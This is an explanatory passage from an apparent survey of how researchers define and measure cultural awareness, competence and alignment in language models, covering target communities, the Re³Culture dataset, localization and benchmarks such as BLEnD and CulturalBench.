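A system can show competence only once the person replies. If they say that they have worked with the colleague for ten years and that the colleague laughs at stiff emails, a competent system would shorten the message and relax the tone while still admitting the mistake. It would keep the relaxed tone if the person returned an hour later for help with a follow-up note. If the person instead explained that both of them work in Toronto and write to each other in English, Japanese verb forms would be irrelevant, but the colleague's expectations about apologies might still matter.

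A good first draft could demonstrate cultural competence under Bhatt and Diaz's definition, but Nejadgholi and colleagues require evidence from several turns of conversation, which is harder to collect. Their stricter usage is closer to the everyday meaning, because communicating well with someone includes responding to what that person says. Cultural competence therefore means communicating effectively and appropriately, and adapting as the conversation goes on.

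A system need not reach the three levels in order. A model can be respectful about a custom that does not exist, or take correction well on a culture about which it had no information. Nejadgholi and colleagues describe the boundaries between the levels as loose, and they do not expect every system to need all three. A narrow question-answering tool may need only awareness, but a school chatbot needs more. In their example, a pupil asks a chatbot why some communities prefer spiritual healing to clinical treatment. The pupil then adds that their own community relies on herbal remedies and rituals, and that some people there worry that modern medicine dismisses them. The chatbot has to respond to the pupil's perspective without becoming less accurate about medicine.

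One weakness of the scheme is that the human models it draws on were mostly for expatriates, students and professionals entering someone else's culture, while many people who use AI want help with relationships inside their own. The Japanese worker probably knows how formal the office is and needs help with the wording, so a paragraph about Japanese etiquette could be accurate and respectful but still not help. Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that evaluators with experience of the culture could help fill it.

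*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival definition that covers more than good conversation. It includes knowledge, adaptive communication, responsive practice, "power-conscious engagement", and critical reflection on cultural assumptions and power. This definition is closer to the health care concepts of cultural humility and cultural safety. In the apology example, a system that met it might ask whether the younger person had really made the mistake, or was expected to apologise because of rank.

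Fang and colleagues used AI models to label 15,934 papers from four large conferences held between 2023 and 2025. Only 95 of them (0.6%) studied cultural competence directly. All 95 dealt with cultural knowledge, the part of competence that is easiest to test with a quiz, and 62.1% dealt with adaptive communication. Neither of the two elements of competence that concern power was among the three most common.

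A model's cultural knowledge is also limited, because no model can have learned about every community. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) proposes that the real goal should be the ability to deal with unfamiliar cultures.

### Google's cultural intelligence

The three levels describe what a system does with a culture once someone has brought it up. Dev and colleagues begin earlier, with a request that may not mention culture. They call their goal cultural intelligence, a phrase that management researchers use for a human ability, and define it entirely by a system's behaviour. The system must detect when culture matters (sensing), work out which culture is relevant (scoping), and respond well (fluency).

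Sensing means telling which requests depend on culture. A system that does this poorly might overlook culture and recommend a taboo ingredient in a meal plan, or add needless regional perspectives to a question about the chemical symbol for gold. Some requests are harder to classify. A haiku has a standard form, but Japanese poets count units of sound called morae, while English writers traditionally count syllables.

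Scoping identifies the culture. The user may name a place or give a less direct clue, such as mentioning poriyal, a dish that suggests southern India and more specifically Tamil Nadu. Earlier messages and the location of the internet connection can also provide clues. The clues may conflict, as when someone connecting from the United States calls their home a "flat". Dev and colleagues want the system to judge how confident it can be, and to acknowledge the ambiguity when the clues are too weak instead of defaulting to a Western answer.

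Fluency is the quality of the response itself, and it has three parts, which Dev and colleagues arrange from simpler to more complex:

- **Epistemic fidelity** means knowledge that is accurate and covers a lot of ground. Asked about a Christian wedding in Kerala, the system should mention the *minnukettu* ceremony and not describe a generic Western church wedding.
- **Representational richness** means showing the variety within a culture or between cultures. A description of a typical breakfast in India should include the parathas of the north and the idli and dosa of the south.
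- **Pragmatic proficiency** means applying the knowledge with suitable content, tone and style. For "no worries" in a formal Japanese business email, the system should choose honorific language over a literal translation.

Epistemic fidelity is close to awareness, and pragmatic proficiency is close to the skill in Bhatt and Diaz's definition. Sensing and scoping are the useful additions. In the apology example, the person makes sensing easy by mentioning Japan, but does not say where the colleague comes from or which language the two of them share. If the person had asked only for help apologising to an older colleague, the system would have had to detect that a good answer depends on missing information.

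Google's scheme covers less of what happens after that. It counts conversation history as a clue for scoping, but its definition does not single out the repair of earlier mistakes. One of the model answers could even fail a test of sensitivity. When a user asks how to disagree with a boss in a meeting, Dev and colleagues want the system to ask for context, then advise direct debate if the setting is Dutch and an indirect approach if it is Japanese. That is a reasonable start, but without some mention of exceptions it reduces each nationality to a single rule.

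### When a system should adapt

Zhou and colleagues sort the field's ambitions differently, into four aims that recur across papers. Researchers want systems to be:

- adaptive, so that output changes with the cultural context
- discerning, so that systems avoid stereotypes and adapt only where people want it
- inclusive, so that systems work for many cultures
- nuanced, so that systems handle each culture in depth

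Zhou and colleagues treat the first two as forms of competence: knowing how to respond differently and knowing when to do so. The last two concern coverage. A benchmark for a hundred countries may be inclusive but shallow, while one that local experts write for a single language may be nuanced but narrow. A developer with enough money could achieve both inclusiveness and nuance.

Adapting and discerning can conflict, and money does not resolve the conflict. When Bhatt and Diaz requested children's stories, the one for an American child featured Tommy, who found a shiny red apple, and the one for an Indian child featured Raj, who lived in a small village and played near a mango tree. The model would earn credit on a test of adaptation for changing the details, but a parent in Mumbai might wonder why the Indian child had to live in a village. People also differ in what they want a system to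 adapt. Zhou and colleagues cite research suggesting that users may want technology to understand their dialect but not to write in it.

The same conflict affects the data. Zhou and colleagues examined the limitations that researchers admitted in 57 papers on culture from 2022 to 2024. In 14% of the papers, the researchers worried that they might have collected stereotypes as cultural knowledge. Other researchers collect stereotypes deliberately, so that systems can avoid them. A sentence such as "Japanese offices are formal" could appear in either kind of collection. An adaptive system would use it to draft the apology, and a discerning one would stop using it once the user described a different sort of office. To test for both, an evaluator needs some cases where the answer should change with the user's culture and others where it should not.

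### Four definitions of cultural alignment

Cultural awareness and competence refer to how well an AI system handles a culture, while cultural alignment refers to its agreement with a group. Researchers disagree about which aspects of the system must agree with which aspects of the group.

*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest definition of alignment, which is fitting a system to the beliefs, values and norms shared by its users from a given culture. The paper draws on work by Hershcovich and colleagues on language technology across cultures and by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel on how conversational systems should behave. To satisfy the definition, a developer would have to find out who uses the system, what those people share, and whether the system's behaviour suits them.

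Xu and colleagues then measure something narrower. They put 260 questions from the World Values Survey to a model and compare its answers with the most common answer in each country:

Alignment score = 100 × (1 − distance between the two sets of answers ÷ largest possible distance)

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the numbered answers. A model that always picks a country's most common answers scores 100. But if 40% of a country's respondents agree with a statement, 35% disagree and 25% are neutral, the reference answer is "agree", and a model that agrees gets full credit for an opinion that most respondents did not express. The survey also samples whole populations, whose views may differ from those of chatbot users.

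*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defines alignment as the degree to which a model's behaviour reflects a culture's common beliefs about what is desirable and proper. This definition does not depend on who the users are, and it covers any kind of behaviour, including decisions a model makes without discussing values, such as which job applicant to prefer. An aligned system would have to act consistently with the culture's beliefs across many tasks. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of answer options in a survey, or asked for a number instead of words, models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries. Answers that change with the format of a question are weak evidence of alignment in this sense.

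A third approach defines alignment as the similarity between a model's survey answers and those of the real person it is told to answer as. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) described individual survey respondents from Egypt and the United States to a model by region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, then compared its answers with each respondent's own.

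They scored this in two ways. The hard score counts exact matches. The soft score gives partial credit on ordered scales. To compute it, they divided the distance between the two answers by one less than the number of options, then subtracted the result from 1. If a respondent chose the second of four options and the model chose the third, the hard score is 0 and the soft score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

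AlKhamissi and colleagues treat the result as a stand-in for the model's knowledge of a culture, so this form of alignment is close to awareness. A system can be aligned in this sense if it accurately predicts people's answers when told to play them, but its answers might follow quite different values when ordinary users talk to it without assigning it a role.

The most demanding definition comes from Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*. It requires a model's responses, across many culturally sensitive situations, to match the distribution of a community's judgements, including the values behind them. A community that splits 60 to 40, for example, should not appear unanimous. The values matter because people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held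 responsible for misinformation, but the first stressed accuracy and the second stressed social harm and public order.

Yao and colleagues asked more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in standard value questionnaires, then choose realistic situations, rank the values that mattered in each and write a response. A person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values that person would rank higher in a concrete situation about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An AI model had mapped the values people named to the questionnaire's categories, and any errors it made would tend to weaken the link. Even so, the result gives little reason to assume that a system that matches survey answers will also match people's judgements in daily life.

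Participants' priorities also changed with the subject. They put more weight on conformity than on self-direction when the topic was law and rights, but more on self-direction when it was personal life choices. Yao and colleagues asked people both for their own views and for what they believed their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same, so a developer who adopts this definition still has to choose between them.

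In the apology example, Xu and colleagues' definition would require a draft that suits the Japanese people who use the system, while Khan and colleagues' would require one that reflects common Japanese beliefs about a proper apology. AlKhamissi and colleagues' method would use survey answers from simulated respondents instead of a draft. Under Yao and colleagues' definition, researchers would ask a broad sample of Japanese people what they would do and why. If 60% would apologise in person and 40% in writing, the system's advice should reflect that split, but the definition does not specify how to do this in one answer to one person. Offering both options would be a sensible way to do it, unlike recommending a letter to a random 40% of users.

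A model can also score well on average even if its answers have lost variety. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) defines alignment as reproducing the behaviour of the group a model is simulating and separately measures whether the model's answers for different groups remain distinct.

### Meeting one definition and failing another

Different tests of the same model can produce quite different results. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 scenarios from published profiles of 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do with it. The correct answer, according to the country profile, is to put it aside to open later. Three fairly small open models either chose between two options or gave advice in their own words.

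When the models were given only the country, they chose the documented behaviour in 75.6% to 87.3% of two-option questions but recommended it in 58.2% to 74.5% of free answers. The formats are not equally hard, because guessing gets half the two-option questions right and the free-answer count excludes partial matches. But the free-answer figures are more relevant, because people who ask an assistant for advice read free answers. A developer who tested only multiple choice could report good cultural awareness and release a system whose advice often did not match its test answers.

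Similarly, a model can describe a group's opinions accurately without being aligned with them. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports earlier research in which models could accurately describe how a group's opinions were likely to divide, but often failed to reproduce that division when generating individual answers. For example, a model might correctly report that 60% of a group support a policy, then support it in 95% of its own answers. Such a model would pass a test of awareness but would not meet Yao and colleagues' definition of alignment.

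Conversely, a model could match Japanese respondents' answers on all 13 topics in Xu and colleagues' survey questions and still write the apology in the wrong verb forms. The topics include religion, migration, security and trust, but not how to address a senior colleague.

Obvious cultural details are also weak evidence that a story suits a community. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of five African communities judged whether the names, foods, clothing and social interactions in illustrated stories written by AI suited the story and the community. The number of recognisable details was not decisive, because a story could include many local dishes and still misrepresent the people.

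The sharpest conflict is between following a user and following a culture's documented norms. Arif and colleagues also gave the models false statements, such as that people in Thailand generally criticise others directly. The share of free answers matching the documented norm fell to between 16.2% and 42.9%. The team rightly counts this as failure, because web pages and users can be wrong about a country. Extra training with such examples raised the share to between 85% and 93%.

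But a competent system is supposed to revise its answer when a user describes local practice. If the Japanese worker says that the office is informal, the system should accept that, whatever a national profile contains. The worker is an authority on that office, though not on Japan as a whole. A developer who trains a model to resist false claims about countries should therefore check that it still accepts what users say about their own lives.

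Users may also want to depart from the norm knowingly. Someone who dislikes deference might ask for a blunt, two-line apology. A system that mentions the risk and then writes the message has communicated well with that person, although most Japanese respondents might consider the result improper. Each goal therefore needs its own evidence:

| Term | Question asked | Evidence needed | What success leaves unproved |
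|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural awareness | Does the system have accurate knowledge of a group's customs, norms and history? | Correct answers on a wide range of facts about the group | That it uses the facts well or presents them respectfully |
| Cultural sensitivity | Does it describe differences respectfully, without treating one culture as normal? | Expert ratings of tone and framing in single answers | That its facts are right, or that it can respond to correction |
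| Cultural competence | Does it communicate effectively and appropriately, and adapt as a conversation goes on? | Conversations in which users add cultural information, with ratings of how the system responds | That it will cope with cultures outside the test, or agrees with anyone's values |
| Cultural intelligence | Does it notice when culture matters, identify the culture and respond well? | Requests with and without cultural content, some with clear clues and some ambiguous | That it repairs mistakes over a long conversation |
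| Alignment with users' shared values | Does it suit the beliefs, values and norms of its users from a culture? | Information about who the users are, and their judgements of its behaviour | That it suits users who disagree with their group |
| Alignment with a culture's common beliefs | Does its behaviour reflect what the group considers desirable and proper? | Consistent behaviour across tasks and question formats | That minorities share those beliefs, or that acting on them is right |
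| Alignment with survey answers | Does it give the answers that respondents gave? | Real survey responses, and the model's answers to several wordings of each question | That it follows the same values in ordinary requests |
| Alignment with judgements in concrete situations | Do its responses match the spread of a community's judgements and reasons? | Judgements on realistic cases from a broad sample of members | Which response is best for a particular user |

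## Deciding whose culture a system should serve

Pursuing any of these goals requires choosing a target community, the group whose needs, norms or values the goal refers to. In the apology example, the obvious choice is Japanese people, but the worker also belongs to a company, a generation, a region and perhaps a religion, and any of these could matter more to the older colleague than nationality. Developers often choose based on what data exist. Answers to the World Values Survey are available for dozens of countries, but a developer who wanted to know how offices in Osaka handle apologies would probably have to ask people who work there.

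### Cultural proxies

*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda et al., 2024) reviewed 90 papers on culture and language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers defined it only implicitly, through their datasets, so that a set of questions about Indonesian food, for example, stood in for Indonesian culture. The review calls these measurable stand-ins proxies. Demographic proxies identify a group of people by a shared attribute, such as region, language, religion, ethnicity, age or class, while semantic proxies identify a subject, such as food, kinship, etiquette or values. A quiz about Indian festivals uses both, with India as the demographic proxy and festivals as the semantic one.

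Researchers have mostly chosen the same few proxies. Of the 90 papers, 37 used region as the demographic proxy, 35 used language, and 17 used both. Of the 55 papers with a semantic proxy, 25 dealt with emotions and values, partly because existing surveys supply ready-made questions. Adilazuarda and colleagues also point out that researchers' choice of demographic groups follows Western debates about diversity, so they have paid little attention to caste, which may matter more than race to a user in India.

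Researchers know that their proxies are crude. Of the 57 papers that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture. When the researchers listed the limitations of their work, 40% said that they had covered only a few cultures, 28% that their proxy missed variation within a group, and 12% that a fixed dataset could not keep up with a changing culture. These figures count only the limitations that researchers reported, so the problems are probably more common. More data would not solve all of them. Adding fifty countries to a benchmark would improve its coverage but would not capture the differences within each country.

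### From the nation to the individual

Nations are a popular unit for defining culture because so much information is sorted by country. Some practices are national, such as public holidays and the side of the road on which people drive, but many vary within a country. For *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) recruited five people from each of five regions of India and asked all 25 the same 611 questions about everyday life. They counted a region as having an answer if at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 of the questions, but the answer was the same across all five for only 52 of these, or 39.4%. The most common gift for new parents, for example, was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South and clothes in the East and West.

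This percentage somewhat overstates the differences, because the team counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as a disagreement about fabrics for celebrations. Five people are also a very small sample for a region with more inhabitants than most countries. Even so, participants from the same region agreed on an answer only about 53% of the time, which suggests that culture also varies within regions.

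A model asked about "India" has to draw on the customs of some part of the country. When Madhusudan and colleagues asked eight models questions that named no region, the models chose answers from Central and North India 30% to 40% more often than expected and underrepresented the East and West. A user in Kolkata, in the East, might therefore get a northern custom presented as the Indian one.

A system can detect a user's language more easily than their nationality, and a language comes with forms of address and ways of being polite. But people who share a language may live in very different societies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) uses language names as labels for ten cultures, on the grounds that the languages correspond to major cultural groupings in international data. This puts Chinese speakers in Beijing, Taipei and Singapore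 under one label. Language labels also tend to mean the standard variety, as Zhou and colleagues note, so they leave out speakers of other dialects.

Religion can shape practical matters such as diet across national borders, and values within a country can differ by religion. *A Threat to the Occident?* compares Muslim immigrants with Christian and non-religious natives in four Western European countries. In all four, non-religious people put the least weight on tradition, conformity and security. Muslims put more weight on tradition and conformity than Christians did. A Swedish or Belgian average would hide these differences, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of religion from that of migration. A "Muslim" setting in an AI system would also group together people from many countries who practise their religion differently.

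Considering ethnicity can reveal minorities that are hard to see in national figures, and ethnicity mattered to most of the Nigerians in Google's survey. But a system may guess a person's ethnicity from a name or dialect and then apply a stereotype. A local community, such as a village or workplace, is closer to the norms people use with one another. However, there are far too many of these communities for a developer to study each one, and they have their own internal divisions.

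Only the user can say whether an apology is mainly between two engineers or between a junior and a senior, but a system cannot rely on the user alone. A new user has not told it anything yet, and the success of an apology depends on what the other person expects. Yao and colleagues therefore propose the community as a middle level between one standard for everyone and a separate profile for each person. They suggest that the system can use information about a community as a starting assumption and should revise it when a user expresses different values.

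| Target community | What it makes possible | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | Use of national surveys, laws and statistics; comparison across many countries | Regional, religious and class differences; minorities |
| Language | Easy detection; suitable wording and forms of address | Differences between countries that share a language; dialects |
| Religion | Correct handling of diet, worship and festivals across borders | Differences in observance, country and background |
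| Ethnicity | Separate results for groups that national averages conceal | Mixed identities and disagreement within the group |
| Local community | Norms that members use in a real setting | Internal divisions; links to wider cultures |
| Individual | Respect for a person's own wishes | What other people in the situation expect |

### Following the majority or reflecting disagreement

However carefully a developer chooses a community, its members will disagree with one another. In *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025) sorted 105 benchmarks by three choices: whom to align with, what to align, and whether to follow the majority or reflect diversity. Of the cultural groups, 37.9% were defined by region and 28.9% by language. The most common elements of culture were social and political relations (25.1%) and speech and language (20.9%). The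 last choice was the most lopsided, with all but about three of the benchmarks (97.1%) following the majority.

Scoring a benchmark by the majority's practice is simple, because each question has one right answer. This is reasonable for road rules, but on questions about weddings or the care of elderly parents, it counts a minority's practice as a mistake. A developer who trains a model to do well on such a benchmark will teach the model to do the same.

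*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that what a group acknowledges as its culture is usually independent of its members' social class or education, so it is a mistake to measure cultural alignment with surveys broken down by such attributes. The argument is plausible for shared knowledge, since rich and poor Indians alike know what Diwali is. It is weaker for values, because people can recognise the same tradition and disagree about whether to follow it.

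Even a score that uses the full range of survey answers can favour the majority. *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inferences Quality Benchmark for Community Values* (2025) rejects majority voting because it may discard what the other answers reveal, and instead scores each of a model's answers by the share of respondents who chose it. In a community split 60 to 40, a model that always gave the majority answer would score 0.6, while one whose answers matched the split would average 0.52.

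Variety is not valuable in itself either. *Aligned but Flattened* argues that differences between a model's answers for different groups should reflect differences between real people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on Wu and colleagues' review to recommend checking whether a dataset preserves disagreement within a group and whether the group in the data matches the one the product is claimed to suit. For example, a company that tested its system on students in Delhi should not advertise it as suited to India.

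### Re³Culture

Yao and colleagues built the Re³Culture dataset, published in October 2026, to find out how much such choices affect the values attributed to a community. It contains questionnaires and judgements from 924 participants in four Asian communities: 210 from China, 186 each from Japan and South Korea, and 342 from Singapore.

The team accepted participants whose nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, length of residence, main language, family background and self-identified culture together pointed to the same community. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models. The team then selected people in batches, giving priority to groups that were still underrepresented. It sought a range of ages and genders in every community. It also sought people from five regions in China, from both big cities and other areas in Japan and South Korea, and from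 different ethnic groups in Singapore. The team aimed to cover the variety within each community and does not claim to have matched the exact make-up of its population.

The usual recruitment websites were little help, with only dozens of suitable people on Prolific for China and Singapore, so the team hired local firms, at a total cost of about $15 per participant-hour in China and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore. The screening left out people who know nothing about AI, and probably also some people with mixed backgrounds, such as someone from a Korean family who grew up in Osaka. More than 80% of respondents called cultural alignment at least "somewhat necessary", but three of the four answer options were positive.

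The team drew candidate questions from real conversations with chatbots and from existing collections of questions about values. An AI model removed questions that seemed unrealistic or that facts alone could settle. The team then kept questions that involved a real conflict between values and on which models role-playing different cultures set different priorities. Participants rated each candidate from 1 to 5 for its importance in their culture, its distinctiveness and its plausibility, and answered only those they rated at least 4 on all three. They could choose among 15 broad topics, including family, work and religion.

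Letting participants reject questions gave them some control over what counted as cultural. But AI models had already narrowed the pool of questions, so participants might never have seen a conflict that is obvious to people in Seoul but absent from the models. The communities still made different choices. Singaporeans picked religion and politics each about 2 percentage points more often than the average of the four communities, and Chinese participants picked family 1.27 points more often.

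Participants answered a questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 5, about ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and self-direction. The team adjusted each person's scores to show which values that person ranked above others. Demographic groups within a culture, defined by age, gender, region or ethnicity, differed by an average of 0.306 points per value, almost as much as the 0.354 points between cultures.

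The gap between those two numbers would probably be wider in a more varied set of countries, since China, Japan and South Korea share a Confucian heritage. Averages for small groups also vary more by chance, so Yao and colleagues drew random subsets of each community for comparison. These subsets stayed closer to the full sample than demographic subgroups did. A developer who can survey only a small sample should therefore prefer fifty people of varied ages and regions to fifty students.

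People's priorities varied widely by topic, which helps to explain why the questionnaires predicted their priorities in concrete situations so poorly. On questions of law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity 20.1% of the total weight they divided among the ten values, and self-direction 15.3%. On personal life choices, conformity fell to 11.5% and self-direction rose to 36.1%. A system that treated its users as generally conformist would therefore give poor advice about careers.

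Developers commonly train models on people's choices between two answers, and they could collect such choices from each community. Yao and colleagues studied what these choices reveal using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from varied backgrounds rated models' answers. They used an AI model to classify the reasons users gave in written feedback on conversations about values and controversies. In 775 conversations, 55.7% of the feedback mentioned helpfulness, 29.5% factual accuracy and 17.4% fluency. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with the user's values. This share did not rise steadily as the values in the two answers diverged. It was 5.7% for the quarter of pairs with the most similar values and 10.4% for the quarter with the most different ones, with higher figures in between.

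People may call an answer helpful partly because it suits their values, so 11.4% probably understates the influence of values. Still, a developer who trained a model on Japanese users' preferences might mainly teach it to write clearer and more useful Japanese.

Re³Culture relies instead on the values that participants ranked before they wrote an answer. An AI judge found that 95.3% of the answers were consistent with the chosen values and that 34.9% clearly reflected their order. When the team swapped each person's top two values, these figures fell to 84.5% and 12.5%. The ranking therefore adds some information, but the test is not very demanding, because participants were told to follow the values they had just chosen and the judge still found most answers consistent after the swap.

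### The case for localization

Re³Culture shows how much work it takes to describe even four communities. Zhou and colleagues argue that much research on culture would do better to aim for localization, or fitting a particular product to a particular audience. Software companies have long translated their menus without waiting for a machine that fully understands language. Similarly, a shopping assistant can avoid suggesting food that breaks a customer's religious rules, and an image generator can show the right banknotes, without being culturally competent in general.

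To localize a system, a developer has to name its audience and its use. The use limits what the system has to know. An email tool for an insurance company in Osaka needs to handle apologies, complaints and requests, but it does not need to explain Shinto weddings, and the company's staff can judge the results. Naming the audience also exposes hidden choices. For example, a website that offers "Spanish" rarely lets people choose a regional variety, so the developer has chosen whose Spanish to support.

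The most important boundary between users may be one that people don't usually call cultural. In Zhou and colleagues' example of a health chatbot, users' medical literacy may matter more than their nationality. A nurse and a shop assistant from the same town might share a language, a religion and festivals, but only the nurse knows what "take on an empty stomach" implies for a drug with a narrow safety margin. A chatbot that adapted to nationality would give both the same explanation, whereas one that adapted to medical literacy could define terms for the shop assistant. Its developer could check whether users then took the right dose.

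How far a system should adapt also depends on its use. A recipe app may improve by suggesting local substitutes for ingredients. A health service may do better with cultural humility, asking patients about their practices instead of assuming they follow their group's customs.

General-purpose assistants are the hardest case for this approach, because their developers cannot list every audience and use. Developers could still localize the most common or most dangerous tasks, such as medical advice in the languages with the most users. The approach also doesn't make companies choose neglected audiences, since a company could localize for ten wealthy markets and truthfully report success in all of them.

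### Global models and regional models

A developer can localize AI by adapting a global model or by building one for a region. A global model can serve a person who moves between Tokyo and Toronto, but it first has to identify which culture is relevant. A regional developer can concentrate on fewer languages and work more closely with local institutions. Researchers can test whether the resulting models match local values better.

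SEA-LION is a multilingual model for Southeast Asia from the national programme AI Singapore. Yao and colleagues tested a recent version alongside two Japanese and two Korean models, general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and 22 versions of a Qwen model that they had trained further on data about single countries. They gave the models value questionnaires and concrete situations in three ways: without mentioning a culture, with an instruction to answer for the target culture, and with the profile of an individual member of that culture.

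The general-purpose, regional and specially trained models came closer to the human answers on the Schwartz questionnaire when they were told which culture or person to represent. But a substantial gap remained, and random subsets of community members matched their community better than the models did. The instructions also did not consistently improve results on open-ended questions. The published results therefore give no reason to assume that a regional model represents its region's values, and Yao and colleagues add that a developer's location is not evidence of this either.

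These tests measured values, and a region may still want its own model for better language skills, local facts or control over the technology. The tests also compared finished products of very different sizes, so they cannot isolate the effect of regional training. SEA-LION's developers built it on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and comparing those two would be more informative. One of the Japanese models likewise started from an OpenAI model, so global and regional systems are not clearly separate. A region can also be at least as varied as a nation. Southeast Asia, for example, includes mainly Muslim Indonesia, mainly Buddhist Thailand and the mainly Catholic Philippines.

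Users of global models cannot rely on a simple instruction to close the gap either. In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) compared models with public opinion in Asia and found that writing in the local language or supplying demographic details only partly reduced the mismatches. They call for systematic audits grounded in each region. Such audits would be useful whoever built the model and would cost far less than training a new one.

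### Who may speak for a community

People can disagree about who belongs to a culture. Zhou and colleagues retell an exchange between two Latina students at an American high school, recorded by the linguist Norma Mendoza-Denton. The first student asks the second in Spanish what she is looking at. The second tells the first that her Spanish isn't good enough and not to speak it to her. Both treat the language as a sign of being Mexican, but they disagree about who has the right to use it. A developer looking for a "Mexican American perspective" would get different advice depending on which student it hired.

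The wording of a question matters as well as who is asked, because people can answer for themselves or for their community. Re³Culture contains both kinds of answer. Personal answers show what members endorse now, though some of this is individual taste. Answers about the community capture norms that everyone recognises, but they may repeat stereotypes, be out of date or leave out less visible members. In the apology example, younger workers might privately prefer a short message while believing that the office expects a formal one. Both facts would help the user, and a developer who recorded only one could mistake it for the whole culture.

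AI models are poor substitutes for asking people about their own views or their community's norms. When Yao and colleagues had models play members of the four communities, the models' answers varied less than the human answers and were generally closer to perceived norms than to personal views. They also tended to resemble the answers of adults aged 18 to 44 more than those of older people. In Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. A company that used simulated Singaporeans to save money would therefore get the least accurate picture of older people and smaller ethnic groups, whom it was already most likely to miss.

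Participatory design goes further than careful sampling because the people a system affects help decide what it should do, instead of only supplying answers. One argument for it is that insiders notice things outsiders would not think to ask about, as the neglect of caste suggests. Another draws on anthropologists' distinction between a "thin" description, an outsider's record of what people do, and a "thick" one, which includes those people's own account of why they do it. If Japanese office workers explain that a written apology would embarrass the colleague by leaving a record, a developer learns when the advice to apologise in person applies. A third argument is that it is fair for people who have to live with a system's mistakes to have a say in how it works.

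Projects differ in how much influence they give participants. The 25 Indian participants in Madhusudan and colleagues' study answered questions the researchers had written with the help of an AI model. Participants in Re³Culture could also reject situations and add values of their own. Neither group could tell a company to change a product or keep it off the market. Cross and colleagues wanted minority members on the boards of American children's services, where they would have had that kind of power.

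The more influence representatives have, the more it matters who they are. Community leaders are easy to find and can speak with authority, but may not share the views of women, young people or dissenters in their group. Open meetings favour people with free time. Developers can reduce these problems by paying participants, recruiting through several channels, publishing who took part and recording disagreements instead of settling them by vote. Some disputes will remain that consulting more people cannot settle. If a council of elders asks a developer to keep a sacred ritual out of an AI system, a younger member who moved away and wants to learn about the ritual may object. The developer then has to decide whether the elders' authority over the ritual extends to that person.

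## Cultural knowledge as the goal

Once a developer has chosen a community and found people to speak for it, the most modest goal is cultural awareness, or knowledge of the group's facts, practices and norms. Facts include the voting age, practices include what people cook for a birthday, and norms include whether a dinner guest should finish the plate. Most other cultural goals depend on this one. An assistant without knowledge of Japanese forms of address cannot write a good apology to a senior colleague, however tactful it is otherwise.

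Fang and colleagues' review showed that researchers test cultural knowledge more than any other goal. This is probably because knowledge is easy to measure. A researcher can put the same question to dozens of models and have a program mark the answers, whereas judging a conversation takes people who know the culture.

### How the tests work

The best-known benchmarks take their questions from different sources, which affects the kind of knowledge they cover. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests everyday facts that people rarely write down, such as the spices they cook with or the sports they play at school. Native speakers wrote the questions. The team then adapted each one to other countries by translating it and changing the country's name, and local people supplied the answers. The benchmark covers 16 countries and 13 languages. One question asks what young people in Spain usually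 drink at a nightclub. A short answer is correct if it matches any of the local annotators' answers, and there is also a multiple-choice version.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* criticises this design. Questions about what people "usually" do call for loose generalisations that locals may disagree on. Some questions also make no sense when reused for another country. The Chinese set, for example, includes a question about the main dish at Thanksgiving, which people in China do not celebrate.

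For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let annotators choose their own subjects. Each annotator described something from daily life, an AI helper turned it into a question with four options, and the annotator revised the question to make it harder for another model. Five people from the country or region then answered it. The team kept 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, on which at least four of the five people agreed. For example, the answer to a question about what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats is a packet of tissues.

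CulturalBench has two scoring rules. In the easy version, the model picks one of four options, so guessing gets 25%. In the hard version, it judges each option separately as true or false and gets credit only if all four judgements are right, which reduces the score for guessing to 6.25%. Chiu and colleagues added the hard version because the options in a multiple-choice question can help a model guess the answer. A simple program that ignored the question and picked the option most closely associated with the country's name scored 40.4%.

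OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, scored 89.6% on the easy version but only about 61% on the hard one, while people scored 92.4% on both. The drop overstates the model's weakness because the hard version requires judging all four options correctly. A model that judged each option correctly 88% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 60% of the time. Models showed a clearer weakness on questions with several correct answers, such as which utensils Chinese people use, where both chopsticks and spoons can be right. They averaged 20.9% on these questions, compared with 49.6% on questions with a single answer.

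Exams already written by local institutions are another source of questions. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collects 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from school, university, professional and licensing exams. A driving test might ask for the speed limit in a town, and the right answer depends on the country. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Exam questions have clear answers and need no translation, but they mainly cover what a school, profession or government expects people to know. About a third of the questions, including those on mathematics and physics, do not depend on the region.

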